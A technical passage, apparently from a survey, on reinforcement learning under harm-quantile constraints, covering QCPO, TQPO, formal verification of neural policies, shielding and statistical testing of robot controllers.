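One way around the problem is to limit CVaR, which is never below the quantile. Jung and colleagues describe two algorithms that do this. Chow and colleagues published the first in 2017 and proved that it converges, but it learns slowly because it collects many complete runs for each update. The second, WCSAC, uses deep learning. Its network estimates only the mean and variance of the total harm, and the algorithm uses them to calculate CVaR as if the harm were normally distributed.

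That shortcut can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy's harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of 18.3 at p = 0.99, so the policy appears to meet a CVaR limit of 20. Its true CVaR is 28, and 1.8% of its runs cause more than 20 units of harm, nearly twice the 1% allowed.

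### Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization

In 2022, Jung and colleagues introduced Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), which they describe as the first method to apply the policy gradient theorem to a quantile. It adds an extra cost to every step, chosen so that the average of the ordinary and extra costs together is close to the quantile. The extra cost is

(w − 1) · (c + γ · q′),

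where c is the ordinary cost of the step, γ is the discount factor and q′ is the quantile at the next state. The weight w measures how likely the run is to end exactly at the current quantile after this action, relative to the average over all actions. Actions that often lead to a total at the quantile therefore become more expensive, and the others become cheaper.

The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so all randomness comes from the policy. Two of the three main test tasks break this assumption because new goals appear at random positions. The extra cost depends on the policy being trained, but QCPO uses the extra cost from the previous version of the policy, which is accurate only if each update is small. It therefore builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update.

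To calculate w, the algorithm needs the shape of the distribution of harm near the quantile. A network estimates 25 quantiles for each state, at levels from 0.02 to 0.98, and the algorithm fits a Weibull distribution to the top eight. Its tail has the form

Pr(H > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α),

where β sets the scale and α sets how quickly large totals become rare. With α = 1 this is the exponential distribution from the example above, and with α = 2 the tail falls about as fast as that of a normal distribution. At p = 0.99, the algorithm would have to extrapolate beyond the highest level its network learns. The weight also varied so much between samples that Jung and colleagues replaced it with a smoothed version that stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

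The last component is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. The policy maximises its expected reward minus λ times the amount by which the quantile exceeds the harm budget r. The algorithm regularly measures the quantile q̂ in 100 runs and sets

λ ← max(λ + 0.1 · (q̂ − r), 0).

This feedback probably explains why QCPO can work with such rough approximations. A badly fitted tail may send an update in a poor direction, but the penalty weight keeps rising as long as the measured quantile is too high.

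QCPO's networks also include a memory that receives the cost of each step, so the policy can learn to track how much of its harm budget it has used.

A theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which an update improves the policy, but the predicted gain has to exceed an error term of

λ · R · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)² · ε/(1 − ε).

R limits how much the quantile can change in one step, and ε measures how far the distribution's curve departs from a straight line near the quantile. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the error term is about 102λ. The harm budget in the experiments was 15, so even an update that lowered the quantile by the whole budget would gain only 15λ from doing so. With these values, the theorem could not guarantee that such an update was an improvement.

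### Measured violation rates

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it, after which it gets a new goal. Each step in which it touches an obstacle counts as 1 unit of harm, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. In the simplest task, the goal alternates between two fixed buttons. In the second, goals appear at random locations, and the third also has moving obstacles called gremlins.

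With ten random seeds per task, QCPO stayed close to its targets of 10% and 20% of runs over budget. PPO-Lagrangian, which applies a multiplier to average cost, kept the average near 15 units but exceeded 15 in 30% to 35% of runs. WCSAC met its target in the simplest task but not in the other two. When Jung and colleagues replaced its normal distribution with a Weibull distribution, it also met the target in the random-goal task, which suggests that the poorly fitted tail caused the failure. QCPO also reached targets of 5% and 2% in two tasks, although this took more training.

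These rates come from the latest 100 training runs, not from a separate test of the finished policy. The algorithm collects about 12 runs between rounds of updates, so 100 runs cover about eight versions of the policy. With a 2% target, those 100 runs should contain only two violations.

In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2024) evaluated QCPO after training and compared it with their own algorithm, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO). TQPO does not need a Weibull distribution. It estimates how a change in the policy would affect the probability of exceeding the current quantile, and makes the actions in runs that exceed that quantile less likely. The exact gradient of the quantile also divides by the probability density at that point. Li and colleagues omit this division because the density is always positive, so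 the omission changes the size of an update but not its direction.

| Task and target | QCPO: runs within budget | QCPO: return | TQPO: runs within budget | TQPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, 90% | 92% | 8.6 | 89% | 16.1 |
| Two buttons, 95% | 97% | 2.1 | 95% | 14.2 |
| Random goals, 90% | 91% | 10.0 | 90% | 14.4 |
| Random goals, 95% | 97% | 3.5 | 94% | 12.5 |
| Gremlins, 90% | 92% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.77 |
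| Gremlins, 95% | 94% | −1.43 | 93% | −0.66 |

The figures are averages over five seeds, and the standard deviation of the rates is at most one percentage point. The budget is again 15. Li and colleagues conclude that TQPO satisfies all the constraints, but its average rate is below the target in three of the six cases. The largest shortfall is in the gremlin task, where 7% of runs exceed the budget and the limit is 5%.

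In that task, the robot can satisfy the constraint without reaching a goal. Its return is the distance it gains towards its goals plus 1 for each goal it reaches, so a negative return means that it tended to move away from them and reached very few. It still stays within its harm budget in 93% or 94% of runs. If the constraint also required it to reach a goal, the harm quantile would probably be infinite.

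A percentile penalty can cover a policy's failure to reach its target. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures by how much each simulated trajectory violates a limit, takes a high percentile of these amounts and penalises the policy if the result is above zero. One of the limits can be on how far the trajectory misses its target. But the penalty has a finite weight, so training may produce a policy that violates a limit slightly if this saves enough fuel.

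### How the multiplier affects the result

Much of QCPO's loss of return seems to come from its multiplier, λ, rather than from the percentile limit. Early in training, the quantile may be several times the budget, so λ rises quickly. Once the policy is safe, λ can fall only slowly, because the quantile cannot be more than 15 units below a budget of 15. λ therefore stays too high for much of training, and the policy becomes overcautious.

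TQPO corrects this by raising and lowering λ at different speeds. When the quantile has recently been above the budget most of the time, λ rises slowly and later falls about ten times as fast. Li and colleagues tested this change separately at the 95% target. In the random-goal task, it raised the return from 5.3 to 12.5, while the share of runs within budget fell from 95% to 94%. A simpler version with two fixed speeds gave nearly the same return but kept only 92% of runs within budget.

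### A surrogate cost for humanoid and flying robots

Mestres and colleagues limit the share δ of episodes in which a robot ever leaves a safe region. If each unsafe step counts as 1 unit of harm, this is a chance constraint with a harm budget of 0. They found that the most direct method, scoring each episode as safe or unsafe, tends to stall learning, possibly because the score provides so little information.

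They therefore use a surrogate cost for each step. In an episode of N steps, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N and a safe step costs −δ/N, and the expected total must be at most zero. This is the same as capping the expected number of unsafe steps at δ, so the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is also at most δ. In training, they raise the cost of safe steps near the edge of the safe region, which penalizes the policy before it leaves that region. The proof still holds because this change never lowers a cost.

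The surrogate can be much stricter than the original constraint. If a humanoid's controller acts 50 times a second, a half-second stumble counts as 25 unsafe time steps. If the humanoid stumbles in 1% of episodes, the expected number of unsafe time steps per episode is 0.25. That exceeds a limit of 0.1, even though 99% of episodes are safe.

Discounting weakens the bound that Mestres and colleagues prove, which is that the violation probability is at most δ times the average of 1/γ^k over the steps k of the episode. They used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 in all their experiments. For the humanoid, with 500 steps and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it is about 115. Since no probability can be greater than 1, neither bound limits the violation probability.

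A stricter constraint would restore the guarantee, but δ would have to fall to 0.33% for the humanoid and 0.002% for the drone. With γ = 0.9999 instead, the drone's bound would be 5.3%, close to the intended 5%. Mestres and colleagues report that discounting worked better in practice, though they do not give results for γ = 0.9999.

The problem may be smaller in the training code, which divides the simulation into segments of 24 or 32 steps and averages the discounted cost from every step of a segment. A collision late in an episode therefore counts about as much as an early one. But the proof bounds a different quantity, so the bound does not apply to this average.

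Their algorithm enforces the constraint without a multiplier, by checking each update PPO proposes against an estimate of how it would change the constraint. If the update fails the check, the algorithm replaces it with the closest one that passes. The theorem that limits violations during training holds only if each update uses enough complete episodes. The squatting task needed about 6,000 updates of a network with more than 160,000 weights. Suppose each component of the estimated gradient lies between −1 and 1, the estimates may be off by 0.1, and the guarantee must hold for the whole training run with probability 94%. The theorem then requires about 800 million episodes per update, but the experiment used the equivalent of about 200.

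### Results in simulation and on hardware

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, with limits on quantities such as its body height and how far it leaned. They also trained a drone to reach changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards it. They ran five seeds per task. In the walking task, their method produced far fewer violations than ordinary PPO, with a similar final reward. In the squatting task, it was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian.

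In the squatting task, ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe steps did about as well as training under a percentile constraint when the penalty had the right weight. The best weight depends heavily on the task, and Mestres and colleagues know of no clear way to choose it in advance. The percentile constraint is easier to tune, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't make the resulting policy easier to certify.

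The policies then ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. Training had randomly varied conditions such as friction, sensor errors and delays to prepare the policies for the difference between simulation and reality. The drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These hardware tests are stronger evidence than the QCPO and TQPO results, which come only from tests in the training simulator. But Mestres and colleagues present the hardware results as demonstrations and don't report the number of trials, so the violation rate of the real robots is unknown.

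### Harm done during training

QCPO trained for five million steps, or about 5,000 runs. Even if it had met a 10% target from the beginning, about 500 of these runs would have exceeded the budget, and it met the target only after an initial period. Exceeding the budget does not matter in a simulator, but it could rule out training on a physical robot.

Two approaches aim to prevent harm during learning. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a network to predict quantiles for each action and compares them with a threshold to control the level of risk while the agent explores. This control depends on the accuracy of the predicted quantiles. Vignola and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, expected harm stays within a limit in every training episode, but the learner must start with a policy already known to be safe.

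### From a measured rate to a guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that a simplified version of TQPO converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, assuming that the objective is strictly concave in the network's weights and so has a single peak. This assumption generally fails for neural networks. Even if it held, the proof would apply only in the limit of endless training, so it would not guarantee that the policy a developer has when training stops satisfies the constraint.

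A guarantee for that policy can come from a separate test. Lu and Yi's second algorithm trains a policy by policy gradients and accepts it only if it passes a test on fresh runs, with a margin for sampling error. The fitted tail, the multiplier and the other training approximations affect which policy is tested, but they cannot make the test unsound because it uses only runs of the finished policy.

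## Proofs about trained neural network policies

A developer who has a model of the environment can use a calculation instead of test runs. The trained network and the model together form a Markov chain, so the probability that a run breaks the requirement has an exact value. However, the chain is often too large to list state by state, and the network is a formula with thousands of weights. Most tools for this problem calculate the probability that an agent ever enters an unsafe state, so exceeding the harm budget must first be expressed as entering an unsafe state.

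### Turning a harm budget into a safety question

The modeller uses the budget-augmented state, here with a counter of the harm done so far, and labels a state unsafe if the counter exceeds r. A tool that bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state then bounds the probability that the harm exceeds r.

A run can also fail by staying within budget and never arriving, so

Pr(H ≤ r) = 1 − Pr(overspending before the goal) − Pr(neither overspending nor arriving).

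In the corridor with the inescapable hole, if sitting in the hole does no further harm and the budget is 3, the policy "always quick" exceeds the budget in 0.6% of runs and falls into the hole within budget in another 2.4%. The total of 3% is acceptable at p = 0.95 but not at p = 0.99. A tool that checked only whether runs exceeded the budget would pass the policy at both levels.

A deadline covers both failures if the modeller also labels as unsafe any state past the deadline in which the agent has not arrived. If every step uses at least one unit of the budget, no deadline is needed, because a run that never arrives will eventually exceed the budget.

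Most tools give an upper bound on the unsafe probability rather than the exact value. If the bound is at most 1 − p, the budget r is valid. A developer can repeat the check with different budgets. The smallest budget that passes is at least the harm quantile, but may be well above it.

As in exact computation, the counter multiplies the number of states, so a budget of 100 makes the model about 100 times larger. If the states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, the counter adds one dimension to the model. The network stays the same unless the policy takes the remaining budget as an input.

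### Running the network on every state

The most direct method runs the network on each state the policy can reach, without analysing the network's weights. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker use this method to build a Markov chain. Starting from the initial state, they run the network to get the probability of each action, add the states that can follow, and repeat until no new states appear. Suppose that in one state the policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, and that these actions lead to a state C with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. The chain then moves from that state to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. When the chain is complete, the model checker Storm calculates the probability of interest.

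| Task | States in the chain | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross a busy road | 496 | Crosses with probability 0.7 | 11 seconds |
| Avoidance: dodge two moving obstacles | 15,625 | Collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84 | 22 minutes |
| Crazy Climber: climb a wall under falling objects | 40,960 | Eventually collides with probability 1 | 22 minutes |

The Freeway result implies that this policy's harm quantile is infinite at every level above 0.7, no matter how the modeller scores harm.

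All three policies choose their actions at random. Gross and Spieker also checked a simplified version of each policy that always takes the most likely action. In Crazy Climber, the simplified policy never collides, but the original is certain to collide eventually. Inspectors therefore have to check the same version of the policy that will run.

Nearly all the time goes into building the chain. At the same speed, adding a counter for a budget of 100 would increase the time for Crazy Climber from 22 minutes to about 37 hours. But a policy that ignores its budget gives the same output at every counter value, so a program can store the network's output for each original state. Reusing these outputs should save most of the extra time, because Storm needed only 0.4 seconds to build and check the Crazy Climber model without the network.

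The size of the network hardly matters. One of the policies has 1,024 neurons in each of its two layers. But the model must have finitely many states, and the policy may use only the current state. QCPO's networks carry a memory from step to step, so they qualify only if the modeller adds that memory to the state.

### Grouping similar states

A pole balancing on a cart can have infinitely many positions and speeds, so in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker group states into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable. For each box, they calculate bounds on the network's output to check whether it always chooses the same action there. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the box in half and try again. They then calculate a new box that contains every state the action can lead to.

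The boxes form an MDP in which an imaginary opponent decides where in a box the agent is. The highest failure probability this opponent can cause is an upper bound on the real policy's failure probability. The bound can be too high because the opponent may pick a different point at every step, including points that no real run would reach.

Accumulated harm could make this worse. Suppose a robot walks over alternating rough and smooth tiles and does one unit of harm on each rough one, for a total of 5 units in ten steps. If a box contains both kinds of tile, the opponent can put the robot on a rough one every time, and the calculated harm is 10 units. Using smaller boxes reduces the error but takes longer.

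Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a pole on a cart, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The only randomness was a fault that made an action execute twice with probability 0.2. They could analyze seven steps ahead. Analyzing the pendulum took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes, and proved that it could not fail within seven steps from some starting positions.

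Bacci and Parker's later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extends this to networks that choose actions at random. An optimisation program finds the range of probabilities that the network gives each action within a group of states, and the method splits the group if the range is too wide. The result is an interval MDP, in which the opponent also picks the probabilities within their ranges. The groups can be rectangles, octagons or other shapes, and merging a group into a larger one that contains it saves time.

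| Task | Steps ahead | Grouping | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0 | 111 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles, merged, wide ranges | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons, narrow ranges | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles, wide ranges | 0.057 | 69 |

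The bouncing-ball policy never fails within 20 steps, yet the quickest analysis gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure probability. A high bound may therefore reflect a loose analysis more than an unsafe policy. At p = 0.99, only the bouncing-ball policy would pass, and the best bound for cruise control is three times the allowed violation probability.

These horizons are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. If each step adds at least one unit of harm, checking a budget of r requires a horizon of r + 1 steps, so a seven-step analysis can check a budget of at most 6.

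### Splitting groups only where it matters

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the limit on the number of steps. Its method groups states by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether x + y ≤ 1. At first the only condition is whether a state is unsafe, which gives two groups. If the highest failure probability in this crude model is no greater than the allowed failure probability, the policy is safe.

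Otherwise, the algorithm collects the most likely paths to an unsafe state until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. It then checks whether these failures can happen. A path may be impossible in the original model, or the network may choose a different action along the way. The paths may also start in different states. If the limit is 0.15 and two paths have probability 0.1 each, they break the limit only if they start from the same state. If this check fails, the algorithm adds a condition that separates the wrongly grouped states and starts again. The original model has finitely many states, so this process must end, though it can take a very long time.

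The algorithm also tightens upper and lower bounds on the failure probability by repeating the check with different limits. Vinzent and colleagues ran it on 32 test cases, with networks of two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They allowed 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each case and aimed for bounds no more than 0.05 apart. In the block-stacking tasks, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and the policy fails if too many lie there. In the transport task, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one.

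| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Transport | 16 or 32 | 0.1 to 1 | Not finished |

The table shows selected results. Its probabilities are for the worst starting state. The algorithm finished in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of those, it showed that the policy fails at least 95% of the time. The lowest failure rate it could guarantee was 19%.

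The lower bounds show that the guarantees are weak partly because the policies themselves fail too often. Every policy tested fails in at least 10% of runs from its worst starting state, so no method could have certified any of them at p = 0.99. The experiments therefore don't show how well the algorithm would work on a policy that is safe enough to deploy.

Checking one stated limit directly is sometimes faster than finding the interval with an incremental search, but not always. For one four-block policy, the direct check proved a limit of 0.5 in 399 seconds, while the search took 1,145 seconds. For another, the direct check never finished, but the search proved the same limit in 2,056 seconds.

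Vinzent and colleagues also tried five standard probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Together, these solved one case, a six-block problem that took Storm 180 seconds and the new algorithm less than 80. To use these checkers, the team had to write the network's arithmetic into the model, neuron by neuron, so the comparison does not cover the approach of Gross and Spieker, who run the network outside the model checker.

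None of the 32 cases includes a harm counter, but one would fit this framework without changes to the theory, because the state variables are whole numbers within fixed limits and each step may add a constant to them.

### Certificates that anyone can check step by step

Another approach is to look for a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a simple condition at each step. This avoids building an abstract model. Finding the function may be hard, but checking it requires looking only one step ahead.

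Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, use such functions to bound accumulated reward, which can equally be harm. For an upper bound, the function h must satisfy

cost(s) + E[h(next state)] ≤ h(s)

in every state s before the end of the run, and h must be at least some number K in every final state. The expected harm of a run that starts in s₀ is then at most h(s₀) − K.

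For "always quick" in the original corridor, let h be 1.25 while the robot is in the corridor and 0 at the far end, so K = 0. Each attempt adds 1 to the harm and fails with probability 0.2. The condition holds because 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.25. The expected harm is therefore at most 1.25, which is its exact value.

To see why this works in general, let Yₙ be the harm done in the first n steps plus the value of h in the state the agent has then reached. By the condition, the harm done in the next step plus the expected new value of h is at most the current value of h, so Y does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Since Y starts at h(s₀), its expected value after any fixed number of steps is at most h(s₀).

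The end of a run comes at a random time T, not after a fixed number of steps. A result called the optional stopping theorem extends the bound to T if the expected length of a run is finite and Y can change by only a limited amount in one step. At the end, Y equals the total harm H plus the value of h in a final state, which is at least K. Therefore

E[H] + K ≤ E[Y_T] ≤ h(s₀),

and subtracting K gives the result.

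For harder problems, Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as h. They check that the condition holds with a safety margin at each point on a grid of states. Because the policy, the environment and h can each change only at a limited rate, the margin guarantees that the condition also holds between grid points. They add any states that fail the check to the training data.

The margin includes the largest possible cost of a step, so the bound on expected harm is at least that cost times the expected number of steps. This doesn't loosen the bound if every step has the same cost, but it makes the bound useless when harm is rare. For a robot that takes 200 steps and has a small chance of one collision with a cost of 1, the bound would be at least 200. Using the actual cost at each grid point, plus an allowance for how fast the cost can change, would avoid this.

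Zhi and colleagues also bound the probability that the total exceeds a given amount, which, unlike a bound on the average, is close to what a harm quantile requires. However, the proof mistakenly applies an inequality for a single step to a whole run, so the resulting probability can be far too low. For the corridor, the formula gives a probability of about 2 in 100 billion for 10 or more units of harm, but the true value is 0.2⁹, or about 5 in 10 million. A correct version would divide the exponent by the number of steps, which makes the bound much weaker for long runs.

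The same kind of argument gives a percentile directly if the state includes the harm done so far. The certificate is a function g that is never negative, is at least 1 once the agent has exceeded its budget, and does not rise on average. The expected value of g after any number of steps is therefore at most its starting value, and so is the probability that the agent has exceeded its budget, because g is at least 1 in every such run. In the corridor, g can be 0.2 to the power of the number of units left. With 3 units left it is 0.008, and the average after one attempt is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.008. The probability of exceeding a budget of 3 is therefore at most 0.008, which certifies that budget at p = 0.99.

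Zhi and colleagues describe work by Žikelić and colleagues, who train controllers with a guaranteed probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, with no time limit. If the state included accumulated harm, that guarantee would be the full percentile requirement. The method assumes that the environment changes gradually with the state, so a collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1 would violate this assumption. The modeller would have to replace it with a gradual cost that is never lower than the original.

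The tests of reward martingales covered four standard control problems with two or four state variables. Training and checking took between 9 and 38 minutes in the cases with reported times. The largest policy network has two layers of 300 neurons, or about 90,000 weights, roughly half as many as Mestres and colleagues' network for a squatting humanoid. The number of state variables is a greater obstacle than network size, because a grid with ten points per variable has 10,000 points for four variables and 10⁶⁰ for sixty.

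### Shielding the learner

A shield is a program that sits between the agent and the environment and restricts which actions the agent can take, which removes the need to analyse the network. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within a stated limit, both during and after training.

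First, an algorithm calculates β for every state, an upper bound on the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that an agent can achieve from there. For an unsafe state, β is 1. The shield then adds to the state a number q, the probability of failure that the agent is still allowed, which starts as the whole violation allowance. With each action, the agent also proposes a new q for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal only if every new q is at least β for its state and the average of the new values is no more than the current q. The 2022 recursion of Li and colleagues divides the allowance in the same way, but here a learner chooses the division.

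Under the shield's rule, q does not rise on average, and it equals 1 in every unsafe state. By a martingale argument, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most the starting value of q. This argument does not use the network's weights, so the guarantee holds even for an untrained network.

Suppose the corridor robot has a harm budget of 2 and a violation allowance of 0.01. After one failed quick attempt, it has one unit left, and its best option is to try again, which fails with probability 0.2. Starting with a quick attempt therefore leads to exceeding the budget with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is above the 0.01 allowance. The shield blocks the robot from always starting this way, but allows it to choose at random, starting quickly a quarter of the time and carefully otherwise.

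One experiment imposes a harm budget of this form. An agent manages a data buffer for 40 steps and may use its fast setting at most 20 times, with at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding that limit. The state includes a count of fast actions, so there are 21 buffer levels times 22 counter values, or 462 states. There is no goal, so this is a chance constraint with r = 20 and p = 0.999.

The other experiments limit only the probability of entering an unsafe state.

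| Task | States | Violation allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid bombs, two versions | 81 and 900 | 0.05 |
| Cross a bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 0.01 |
| Pacman with one ghost | More than 100,000 | 0.01 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shielded PPO with PPO alone, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, another standard algorithm for constrained learning. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. In the bomb and bridge tasks, it reached almost the highest possible reward. It learned somewhat more slowly than PPO alone, and much more slowly on the bridge, where the shortest route is too dangerous. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint but did not find a high-reward policy in every task.

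The shield requires a finite model of everything that affects safety. The model can omit everything else, such as the coins that the agent collects in Pacman. Omitting the coins made it possible to calculate β even though the full game has far more states.

A limit on the failure probability still allows some failures. Pacman trained for 500,000 steps with at most 1,000 steps per run, so there were at least 500 runs. An allowance of 0.01 permits an average of up to five failures in 500 runs. The guarantee also depends on keeping the shield in place after training, because the network may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield blocked. A shield against overspending does not make the agent reach its goal unless the modeller also treats a missed deadline as unsafe.

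### How far the methods reach

| Method | Main assumptions | Time limit | Largest reported problem | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Spieker | Finite model, policy without memory | None | 40,960 states | Exact for the model |
| Bacci and Parker, boxes | Predictable environment with random faults | 7 steps | About 225,000 boxes | Upper bound only |
| Bacci and Parker, interval MDP | Predictable environment, random policy | 6 to 20 steps | Networks with two layers of 64 neurons | Upper bound, from 0 to 0.63 |
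| Vinzent and colleagues | Whole-number state variables | None | 8 blocks, two layers of 32 neurons | Within 0.05 if it finishes |
| Zhi and colleagues | Predictable environment with noisy sensors, runs that end | None | 4 state variables | Bounds on the average; faulty proof for the tail |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Finite model of what affects safety | None | More than 100,000 states | Limit holds by design |

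The size figures are not directly comparable, because a box or a group can represent a vast number of states. All the methods prove something about the model, so an error in the model can invalidate the result in the real world.

None of these six papers certifies a harm quantile for a neural policy. Four cover only the probability of reaching certain states or similar events. The buffer experiment by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues comes closest, but it limits harm without including a goal, and its guarantee applies to the shield rather than the network. The tail bound by Zhi and colleagues concerns the right quantity, but its proof needs to be corrected.

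For small finite models, the necessary theory exists but has not been applied. A modeller can take the Markov chain that Gross and Spieker build from a policy, assign a harm value to each step, and run Ummels and Baier's algorithm on it. This would give the exact harm quantile of that network in that model.

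## Statistical tests of a policy that can only be run

If a network is too large to analyse and nobody has a model of its environment, an inspector can still run the policy many times, add up the harm in each run and note whether the agent reached its goal. This method, called statistical model checking, treats each run as one random draw of the total harm H and does not estimate transition probabilities. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, point out that the strength of the result depends only on the number of runs and the error the inspector accepts. A robot hand with 20 joints therefore needs no more test runs than the corridor robot.

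### Runs without a violation

Suppose the inspector fixes the harm budget r and the level p in advance. A run is a violation if it exceeds the budget or misses the goal. If a policy breaks the requirement, each run succeeds with a probability below p, so n independent runs all succeed with a probability below p^n. An inspector who passes a policy only after n clean runs therefore passes a bad one with probability at most α if

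p^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln p.

| Level p | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The number is close to 3/(1 − p), so a violation allowance ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs.

The inspector can count a run only after it ends. A run can stop as soon as it exceeds the budget, and one still unfinished at a set deadline counts as a violation.

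The clean-run test limits how often a bad policy passes, but it also fails many good ones. In the corridor, "always quick" stays within a budget of 3 in 99.2% of runs, so it meets the specification for p = 0.99. But the chance that all 299 test runs stay within budget, as the test requires, is 0.992^299, or about 9%. With a budget of 4, the policy passes 62% of the time.

### Allowing a few violations

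An inspector can tolerate up to k violations by making more runs. A policy whose violation rate is exactly 1 − p passes with probability

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · (1 − p)^j · p^(n−j),

and a worse policy passes less often. The inspector chooses n so that this sum is at most α. Vincent and colleagues note that this bound is the one-sided version of a classical one by Clopper and Pearson, and that no method can improve on it without adding randomness of its own.

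| Violations allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed, p = 0.99, 95% confidence | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | 1,693 |

With a budget of 4, "always quick" has a 96% chance of passing the test that permits three violations in 773 runs. With a budget of 3, its violation rate is 0.8%, so close to the permitted 1% that the inspector would need about 19,000 runs to give it a 90% chance of passing.

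The inspector has to choose k, the number of violations allowed, before the test. Suppose an inspector plans 299 clean runs, sees one violation, and extends the test to 473 runs, passing the policy if there are no more. A policy with a violation rate of just over 1% then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found this mistake in widely used software. Of ten tools that keep sampling until the result is precise enough, only two used a sound method by default. Many tools also rely on approximations that fail for rare events. The textbook normal interval, for example, has zero width when there are no violations, so ten runs without a violation would seem to prove that a policy never fails. Inspectors who want to stop early can use a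 sequential probability ratio test, which is sound if wrong answers are acceptable when the true probability is within a stated margin of the threshold.

### Estimating the harm quantile

If no budget is given, the inspector can use the largest total from 299 runs as the budget at p = 0.99. This total is below the true quantile only if all 299 runs did less harm than the quantile. Each run has at most a 0.99 probability of doing less, so the chance of error is again at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%. With more runs, the inspector can use a lower-ranked total, such as the second largest of 473 or the fourth largest of 773. A run that never reaches the goal counts as infinite harm, so the method tests whether the policy reaches the goal as well as whether it stays within the budget.

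The true quantile for "always quick" is 3, but the largest of 299 totals equals 3 in only 9% of tests. It is 4 in 53% of tests and 5 or more in 38%, so the certified budget is usually at least one unit too high.

Vincent and colleagues checked the method on a simulated running robot. They repeated a 100-run test 1,000 times, and the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. But they used a level of 0.7 and 80% confidence, for which 100 runs are more than enough.

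A quantile is easier to test than an average or CVaR, because those also depend on the size of harms that may be too rare to appear in a finite sample. Budde and colleagues give an example in which one run in 1,000 has a very large total and the rest have a total of zero. They repeatedly drew 500 runs and calculated a 95% normal interval for the average, which contained the true value in only about 39% of repetitions. In the others, the rare outcome had not occurred. Vincent and colleagues therefore need to know the maximum harm of a run before they can bound its average or CVaR. At p = 0.99 and 95% confidence, their CVaR bound is no better than that maximum until the inspector has made 14,979 runs.

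### Bounding the whole distribution at once

The methods so far fix either the budget r or the level p in advance, so that the runs can determine the other. An inspector who picks the most impressive pair of p and r after seeing the results needs a stronger guarantee.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, obtain one from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(x) be the true probability that a run does at most x units of harm, and F̂(x) the share of n test runs that do. With probability at least 1 − α, the two differ by at most

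Δ = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

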